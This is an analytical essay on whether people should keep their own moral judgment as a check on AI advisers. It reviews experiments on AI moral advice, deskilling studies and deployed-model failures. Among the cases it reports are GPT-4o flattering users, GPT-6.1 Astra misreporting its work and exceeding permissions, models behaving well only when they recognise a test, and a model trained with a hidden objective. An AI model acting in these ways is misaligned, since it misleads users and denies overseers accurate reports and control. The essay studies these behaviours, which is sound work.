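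The researchers measured how far participants' answers were from the ones they had heard, so a lower score means more influence. The average was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. Reasons made the AI about as influential as a unanimous group of people. This result depends on how the researchers derived their reference answers from the control group's, which the paper doesn't make clear. But their interviews fit their interpretation. Participants who heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI, which one called "a soulless machine", while those who also heard reasons more often treated it as a guide.

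Reasons mattered a lot in the Moscow experiment but hardly at all in the other two, which may be because the recommendations differed. Many people can imagine selling the laptop for $300, so a recommendation to do so seems good enough without reasons. A recommendation that offends common moral views raises suspicion if it comes without reasons, and a philosophical justification can remove that suspicion. If this is right, people have some protection against an AI that makes repugnant recommendations without explanation. But a chatbot with corrupted values would still explain itself fluently, because chatbots usually explain their answers.

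Venerina and colleagues also had participants write down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons. People who gave in to the group had often kept their own opinion, which they could have acted on later, while those who went along with the AI seem to have changed their minds.

People might try to guard against bad moral advice by asking a second adviser or by deciding before they read any advice. *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation (Wolff, 2026), tested both precautions. When an AI and a human gave conflicting advice, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and they did not generally favor either source. A second opinion therefore helps only if the better advice also seems more helpful. When people decided first and then received opposing advice,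 they became much less likely to stick to their decision, particularly in everyday dilemmas. Someone who writes down her own answer before reading the AI's has a record of any disagreement, but she may well still abandon her answer.

### Changes that last

An AI may also change the judgment that people would use to check it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one conversation could do this. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of about 23 used a 9-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four others with a chatbot that kept the conversation off moral questions.

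If someone had rated an act above 5, the first chatbot argued for leniency, and if below 5, for strictness. The average ratings changed as follows:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted for two weeks and that participants were unaware of it. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. The researchers infer that participants didn't notice any attempt to influence them because they found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it.

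Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway. The neutral conversations don't show how large that tendency is, because those ratings started near the middle. The researchers report that additional analyses rule out this tendency as the explanation for the change in ratings, but an experiment in which the chatbot sometimes argued for more extreme ratings would be more convincing.

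If the effect is real, talking to an assistant whose values are drifting could make even people who still practice moral reasoning less likely to notice the drift.

### Advice that flatters

An AI adviser that sides too readily with its user is a more realistic failure than one that gives absurd advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study that the Associated Press reported, measured how common this is and how it affects people. The researchers tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51%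 of cases on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these conflicts, without knowing what the forum had decided. They read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering AI. The table shows how people who got flattering replies differed from those who got the other kind:

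| Experiment | People | Felt more "in the right" by | Less willing to make amends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style of reply | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% | 10% |

Making amends included apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things and changing one's behavior. Participants rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Neither a neutral tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect on their judgment. Flattery affected participants more when they thought their adviser was objective.

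Both groups got advice, so part of each percentage difference may come from critical replies that made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, and some people who intended to apologise may never have done it. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, so the imagined conflicts are clearer evidence of bad advice, though only if the forum judged them correctly.

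An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests how flattery works. The flattering AI mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to discuss their point of view. To recognize the problem with such advice, a reader has to notice what it leaves out. In the laptop case, the advice might explain very well what the seller could do with an extra $100 but never mention that the uncle is expecting a laptop.

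This finding casts more doubt on the reserve than the AdviceAI experiments do. Participants in those experiments gave the absurd adviser terrible ratings, so its developer would at least have learned of the problem. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering adviser above the honest one, so a company that retrained its assistant to please them would reinforce the fault. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 shows that the danger also exists outside the laboratory.

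But people don't always prefer agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then built three AI advisers for each person. Suppose someone values close relationships above achievement and is deciding whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommends the party because friendship matters. Another recommends the party because it would be good for their reputation. The third appeals to friendship but recommends staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

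Across eight dilemmas, participants chose the third kind of adviser 40% of the time, the first 31%, and the second 29%. They seemed to like an adviser that shared their values but disagreed with them. That is encouraging if they wanted to test their own views, but Park and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision. The researchers also inferred which choice each participant favored from the questionnaire instead of asking directly. A corrupted adviser could exploit the same preference by appealing to its user's values to defend a bad recommendation.

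Participants became more cautious when the AI had more power. In a later part of the study, they rejected all the advisers in 12% of choices about which to consult on a task. This rose to 27% when the adviser would draft a message for them to review, and to 38% when it would act on their behalf. People with stronger value preferences were also more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or let it write a draft. This fits Krügel and colleagues' suggestion that people with firm moral convictions would rely less on chatbots, although the analysis was exploratory and firm convictions don't imply good judgment.

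### Practice, time and other people

None of these researchers compared people who had lost moral skill with people who had kept it, so the experiments don't directly test whether the skill helps people notice bad advice. Cheng and colleagues checked whether demographics, personality and attitudes to AI could account for their results, and flattery remained the main influence. But none of these is a measure of moral competence, and someone with long experience of settling disputes might have noticed the missing uncle.

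The experiments were also short. Krügel's participants spent about five minutes on theirs, and only Teng and colleagues checked on people later. Most of the answers had no real consequences. Someone who moves a slider 7 points towards selling the laptop to a stranger doesn't have to phone his uncle. If the choice were real, he might think harder about it, but he might also be more tempted by the $100.

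Most participants also faced the adviser alone. In ordinary life, people show strange advice to their friends, complain to companies and talk to journalists, so a society can catch a fault that most individuals miss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an assistant gives moral advice in a million conversations a month and that 1% of them lead to a complaint. If its advice gets worse and one more conversation in every 500 leads to a complaint, the company receives 12,000 complaints instead of 10,000. Chance would usually change the total by only a hundred or so. A reserve of people who notice bad advice can therefore work even if it is very small, provided that somebody counts the complaints and that worse advice produces more of them, though flattering advice might produce fewer.

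The faults in the experiments were also unlike most of the faults that worry defenders of the reserve. Fortune-telling squirrels are much easier to spot than an assistant that gives promises slightly less weight than it did last year. Flattery is closer to that subtler kind of fault, and people did worst on it.

### Whether a thin reserve is worth keeping

People who think the loss of moral skill is harmless can argue that the skill gives little protection against bad advice in the first place. The participants were ordinary adults who still had their moral competence. Those in the AdviceAI experiments believed their job was to evaluate the adviser, so they gave it more attention than most users give a chatbot. A recommendation still swayed them, even without reasons. If competent people are this poorly protected, it hardly seems worth practicing for years to preserve the skill.

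Defenders of the reserve can answer that participants did reject the absurd advice, and that doing so required some grasp of what counts as a reason for keeping or breaking a promise. People who had lost that grasp might accept worse advice. On this reading, the experiments show how weak the reserve is when people have no training, no guidance on what to look for and no one to report to, all of which can be provided.

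Both readings fit the data, but each depends on something the data don't show. The defenders have proof only that people catch gross faults, and a second AI system could presumably catch sentient laptops too, with less effort than keeping a whole population in practice. Human judgment would be most useful for catching subtle faults, which people have so far been poor at noticing. The opponents have to assume that people can't get much better or much worse at this. Researchers could test that assumption by having one group work through dilemmas unaided for several months while another group took AI advice on the same ones, and then giving both groups an adviser with a slight bias towards the $300.

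## Studies of skill loss among users of reliable tools

No published study seems to have measured how well people judge moral questions unaided after taking AI advice for a long time. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, though a journal may have published one. Teng and colleagues came fairly close when they retested people two weeks after a chatbot had argued with them. But they measured how strongly people condemned certain acts, which can change without their moral judgment getting worse.

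Researchers know little about how AI affects mental skills in general. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, from the University of Ljubljana, covers 584 empirical papers, of which only 21 are about recent AI tools. Those 21 rely overwhelmingly on self-reports, which are an especially weak way to measure moral skill because someone who no longer notices moral questions won't notice that he is missing them. The review also searched only for papers about harm and did not grade their quality, so it can't show how often harm occurs.

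One better measure is the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s. People read a dilemma and rank the considerations that matter most in deciding it. Their scores depend on the kinds of reasons they choose, so researchers don't need to agree on the right verdict, though they must assume that some kinds of reasons are more mature than others. Researchers could give the test to people before and after a year of taking AI advice. For now, the nearest evidence comes from arithmetic, programming, medicine and flying.

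### Fractions, reading and programming

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments with Americans recruited online. Random assignment makes the people with and without AI help alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the help. In the first two experiments, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

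Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. These are the results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI:

| Experiment | People | Correct, after AI help | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
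| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, presumably because weak solvers with AI could copy correct answers. The control group therefore ended up with stronger solvers. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, though a 6-point gap would still rarely arise by chance. The difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

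People's unaided performance suffered even though the assistant's answers were accurate. But it isn't clear that anyone lost a skill. The control group had worked through a dozen problems themselves, while many in the AI group had copied answers, so the AI group may just have missed some practice. Missed practice is a weaker explanation for the reading results, since five practice questions can hardly make an adult a better reader. Effort probably explains more of the difference there.

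Skipping gives some idea of how much effort matters. In each experiment, the difference in skipped problems was about half the difference in correct answers. So even if people would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap. The rest came from people who answered incorrectly, perhaps because they tried less hard.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Someone who has just watched an assistant finish a task in seconds may feel that doing it himself takes too long. He also gets no chance to find out what he can manage alone. Both could apply to the laptop seller, who might once have spent an evening thinking about his promise and now finds ten minutes tedious. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might disappear within an hour. They cite an experiment by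 André Barcaui (2025) that found that doing coursework with AI caused lasting harm to undergraduates' performance.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts.

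The programmers with AI scored about 17 percentage points lower on the quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Shen and Tamkin think the others learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. They also watched recordings of every participant's screen and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the AI | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
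| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it do all the work | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions and gradually handed over the work | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

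People who let the AI write the code and then made sure they understood it scored highest. If moral advice works similarly, the seller could take the adviser's verdict and still learn from it by asking why the promise matters more than the $100. But the 26 people were split into six groups, with an average of only four or five in each, so a few unusual people could have produced these differences.

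Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. The 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right. Those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%.

However, people in both studies chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with. Liu's data give some reason to suspect this. The 12% of people who had the AI but reported not using it got 89% right, 12 points higher than the control group, though both groups solved the problems alone. AI use can't explain that difference, so it probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use the AI. A pretest of three easy problems might not detect such differences.

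A fairer comparison requires researchers to decide who gets which kind of help. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students who had the ordinary version did worse on a later test without AI, while a version designed to work like a tutor did less harm. So the kind of help seems to matter even when students don't choose it themselves.

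### Doctors who look for polyps

People who already have a skill may be less vulnerable to skill loss than people who are learning it. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and removes growths called adenomas, which can become cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like an adenoma. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

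*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The system was then used on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

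The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

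The examinations with AI provide a further reason for doubt. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. In earlier randomised trials, this kind of AI raised detection by about eight percentage points on average, so the doctors should have done better with AI if their patients and workload had stayed the same. A change in either could explain the shortfall. The shortfall would also be less surprising if AI helps less than the trials reported. Budzyń and colleagues think this is possible, because exposure to AI may have lowered the unaided detection rates in those trials and so made the AI look more helpful than it was.

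The rate fell more among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, from 25.2% to 22.4%. It also tended to fall most at the centres where it had been highest at the start. This may be because the best doctors had the most skill to lose, but groups that do unusually well by chance in one period also tend to do less well in the next. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

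Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger, a measure that Norway uses because it doesn't require a laboratory result:

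| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, though some individual doctors improved and others got worse. The study is better evidence than the Polish one in some ways, because Pedersen and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and measured the same doctors three times. But some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, and they had also gained over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. The results do not rule out a fall of about five points in either group. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, and people who hardly rely on a tool have little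 reason to lose their skill.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, whereas Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away completely before testing for skill loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once people stop using AI. If so, people might be able to rebuild a safety reserve of skill after an adviser fails. But they need that reserve to notice the failure while they are still using the adviser, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

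Pedersen and colleagues also describe *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study of doctors at one centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, though they might have improved over three years anyway.

Some evidence in this field even goes against never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally. Those who trained with AI did better when they later worked independently. Only six doctors took part, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

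If AI does help beginners learn to see polyps, one reason may be that it shows them where to look. The doctor sees the box and the tissue together and still has to decide whether the growth is an adenoma. Most of Liu's participants got a finished answer instead. An AI moral adviser could tell the seller to keep his promise, or it could point out that his uncle has stopped looking for another laptop and leave the decision to him. The second kind of help would probably teach him more about what to notice, though nobody seems to have tested this with moral questions.

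### Calculators and autopilots

The calculator comparison assumes that people who use calculators lose their arithmetic skills and that the loss does no harm. Two large reviews of research in schools cast doubt on the first assumption. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at arithmetic with pencil and paper. The exception was fourth grade, when children are nine or ten and still learning the basic methods. Sustained calculator use in that grade seemed to hold average pupils back.

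In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies and found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills. Pupils who learned with calculators improved when they could also use them in the test, but the results were mixed when they couldn't.

These pupils still had arithmetic lessons, so the studies show what happens when people get a reliable tool and keep practising, not what happens to adults who stop. If most people who grew up with calculators can still tell that $4,000 is too much for two coffees, that may be because schools kept teaching them arithmetic. The comparison therefore gives less support than it seems to for letting moral skill go, because teachers largely prevented the loss and we can't tell whether it would have been harmless. Defenders of moral practice also have less reason to fear the tool itself, since children can evidently learn arithmetic while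 using calculators.

Airline pilots are closer to the people Vallor and Bainbridge worry about, because automation has taken over much of a pilot's work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, from fully automatic flight to flying by hand with only the basic instruments. They counted the tasks on which pilots made a significant error, such as straying from their course or altitude.

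The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. Bainbridge had expected a worse result for manual skills. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*), working out which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

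Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots years earlier, so they can't show how much skill any of them had lost. Some pilots may always have been weaker at these tasks than at handling the controls. But studies in the 1970s found the same pattern in pilots who took a break from flying. Within months, these pilots became worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were, while their handling of the aircraft held up.

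### Whether moral skill would fade in the same way

None of these studies tested moral judgment, so any conclusion about it is an inference. Moral judgment is mostly thinking, which suggests that it would fade more like the pilots' navigation than like their handling of the controls. But the habits Vallor and Curzer describe also include things people do almost without thinking, such as telling the truth when asked a simple question, and those might last much longer. Someone could then stay honest and kind in ordinary life while getting worse at deciding what to do when honesty and kindness conflict.

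People also practise moral judgment far more often than pilots fly by hand, which may be the best reason to expect moral skill to survive AI advice. Suppose the seller makes 20 small moral decisions a day, such as whether to interrupt a colleague or admit that he forgot to make a call, and asks an AI about one of them. He still makes the other 19 himself, which is far more practice than a programmer gets if she hands all her code to an assistant.

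But he will probably ask about the hardest decision of the day. After ten years he would have made nearly 70,000 easy decisions alone and hardly any difficult ones. It is unclear whether the easy ones would prepare him for a difficult one. Hovd's account of Hugh Thompson suggests that ordinary decency can carry over to an extreme situation, but Thompson had no adviser for the difficult moments earlier in his life. People need to be good at difficult cases to recognise a subtle fault in an AI's advice, because an AI that has begun to go wrong may still be right about all the easy ones.

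How people ask for advice probably also matters. If they treated moral questions as Liu's participants treated fractions, most would ask for the answer and a minority for help in thinking. The AdviceAI experiments are consistent with this, since a bare recommendation swayed people about as much as one with reasons. But Liu's participants had no personal interest in fractions and were paid the same whatever they answered. Someone deciding how to treat his own uncle has more reason to think it through.

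Finally, a loss of moral skill would be harder to see than a loss of the other skills. Liu's participants saw the correct solution whenever they got a fraction wrong, and a programmer's faulty code usually fails to run. If the seller misjudges a promise, his uncle may say nothing, and his uncle may also get angry about a decision that was fair. The seller could get steadily worse for years without any clear sign of it, and he might even grow more confident because the decisions he makes with advice turn out well.

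Detecting even a modest loss of skill takes a lot of data, including in a field with records as good as those for colonoscopy. A laboratory examines the growths that doctors remove, and clinics can count how many patients had an adenoma. Yet to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 825 unaided examinations before the fall and as many after it. The 19 Polish doctors together did fewer than that in each period. The seller may not face that many difficult moral decisions in his life, and no laboratory checks the ones he makes.

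## Cases in which a deployed AI's values went wrong, and who noticed

Human moral skill is worth keeping as a backup only if AI systems' values do go wrong in use and people catch failures that simpler checks would miss. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI have admitted that chatbots they released to the public went wrong. People needed moral judgment to notice some of these failures but not others.

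### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one exchange that circulated online, a user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing several animals, and ChatGPT approved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

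The change came from training, where OpenAI combines several scores to decide which answers to reward. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own, together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Nobody intended the result, so this was value drift, and it happened much as it did in the earlier example of an assistant retrained on sellers' ratings.

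Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured flattery. A small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. The only warning came from employees whose job was to chat with the model and judge its behavior. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update, which it now says was the wrong call.

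By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained.

This is the best case on record for the safety reserve, since people sensed a fault that the tests and the trial had missed. But those who sensed it before release were specialists who knew OpenAI's written principles for the model well, and OpenAI released the model anyway because it gave more weight to the test and trial results. The company has since committed to blocking a launch over concerns like theirs, even when the measurements look good.

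Users liked the update in the trial but complained about it a few days later. These results are compatible because the trial measured average reactions, while complaints can come from a small minority. If 99% of users enjoy the flattery and 1% object loudly, the trial will look like a success, but the release will still cause a public row. OpenAI doesn't report how many people complained, and many of them may have found the flattery irritating without thinking it morally wrong. A model that sided with its users less obviously, like those Cheng and colleagues tested, might have drawn far fewer complaints.

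OpenAI hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. People could tell that the adviser had changed only from its answers.

### Grok's altered instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts publicly on the social network X. Three times in 2025 its behavior went wrong because of the standing instructions it received.

In February, users got Grok to display its instructions and found a line instructing it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

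On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including some about baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions early that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic.

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including ones telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok copied extremist views from users' posts.

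All three are examples of corruption, two by insiders and one through a faulty modification. Noticing them took very little moral skill. In May people only had to see that a reply about South Africa made no sense under a post about baseball. In July they had to recognise that praising Hitler was wrong. Someone who had let an AI make her moral decisions for ten years could presumably still do that.

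A more careful insider could have made the May instruction harder to catch by limiting it to questions about South Africa. The replies would then have looked relevant, and only readers who knew the subject could have seen the slant. It also helped that Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of people could compare them within hours. The laptop seller reads his advice alone, so nobody else would see if it had started to favor the $300.

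After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions. Outsiders can now look for suspicious lines without having to judge Grok's answers, although someone must still recognise them. Publishing GPT-4o's instructions wouldn't have exposed its fault, which came from training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to a Reuters report in CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

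Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that the model had improved in some respects, such as "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its permissions and in telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from doing unauthorised things.

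These faults concern how a model acts for its user, and nobody reported that its moral advice had become worse. But honesty and respect for what other people have permitted are values, and OpenAI found the failures before the public had the model. Parts of the testing need hardly any moral judgment. For example, a tester can check whether a model misreported its work by comparing its report with the log of what it did. It can be harder to tell whether an action exceeded the user's permission, because users rarely list everything they would object to. Deciding how much deception is too much for a release requires moral judgment.

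| Case | What changed | Who noticed, and how | How fast | Did noticing take moral judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training partly on user ratings made it flatter people | Some OpenAI testers, by chatting with it; later, users | Testers before release, users within days | Some, though flattery is also just irritating |
| Grok, February 2025 | An instruction to ignore certain critical sources | Users, by reading its instructions | Within about a week of Grok 3's release | A little |
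| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised instruction on a political topic | Users, from irrelevant replies | Within hours | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions that led it to copy extremist posts | Users and xAI, from public replies | Within 16 hours | Very little |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A new model misreported its work and exceeded its permissions | OpenAI's safety staff, from tests | Before release | Partly, mainly in setting the standard |

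### What test suites can catch

A behavioral test suite gives a model a fixed set of prompts and scores its answers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. Once people had recognised this new kind of fault, engineers could write a test for it and run it on every later update. Those who think the loss of moral skill is harmless can argue from this that if moral judgment is needed only once for each kind of fault, a few skilled people could protect everyone else.

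How much a test suite can detect depends on what it covers. If a suite contains 300 moral questions, a model that fails on 1% of such questions would still answer all of them acceptably about one time in twenty. If that model gives advice in a million similar conversations a month, it gives bad advice in about 10,000 of them. The score also doesn't measure how the model handles kinds of question that nobody thought to include, such as those about parents with dementia.

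Models may also behave differently in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass these tests despite behaving badly with users.

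Some methods search for faults instead of relying on a fixed list. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one called abstractive red-teaming, which looks for categories of question that reliably make a model depart from its intended character. It could find the dementia questions, but the search has to start from a description of the intended character, which people write.

AI systems can now also repair many of the faults that tests measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise ways to retrain a model that showed one of ten alignment failures, or behaviors its developers did not want. The failures included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The agents proposed training methods and data, saw how the retrained model scored on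 several safety benchmarks, and tried again. They also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, because a model that refuses every request would look very safe.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic, which runs the fellowship in which Chen and colleagues did the work, reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents off with ideas from experienced researchers didn't improve their results.

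An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced flattery and political bias with little human help. Results like these weaken one part of the argument for the reserve, because human moral skill isn't needed to repair known faults if machines can repair them faster than people can.

But the agents repaired faults that someone had already described and measured, as the term "well-characterized" in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper indicates. Suppose a company wants its assistant to give good advice about promises and writes a benchmark that includes the laptop case. Someone must decide whether the advice to take the $300 counts as a failure. If the benchmark's author thinks promises between relatives aren't binding, automated researchers will train the assistant to advise breaking them, perhaps very efficiently, and its score will go up. As machines get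 better at optimising what tests measure, more depends on the people who decide what the tests count as wrong.

### Audits and inspection of internals

An auditor may have to look for a fault that nobody has described yet. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with the automated raters that developers use in training. Part of its training text described 52 invented biases of these raters, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

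Three teams had access to the model's internal numbers and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer can, and failed to find it. Four teams and one model are a very small sample, and the teams knew there was something to find. Still, the result suggests that outsiders who can see only a chatbot's answers, including users with good moral judgment, have the worst chance of discovering what it is really aiming at.

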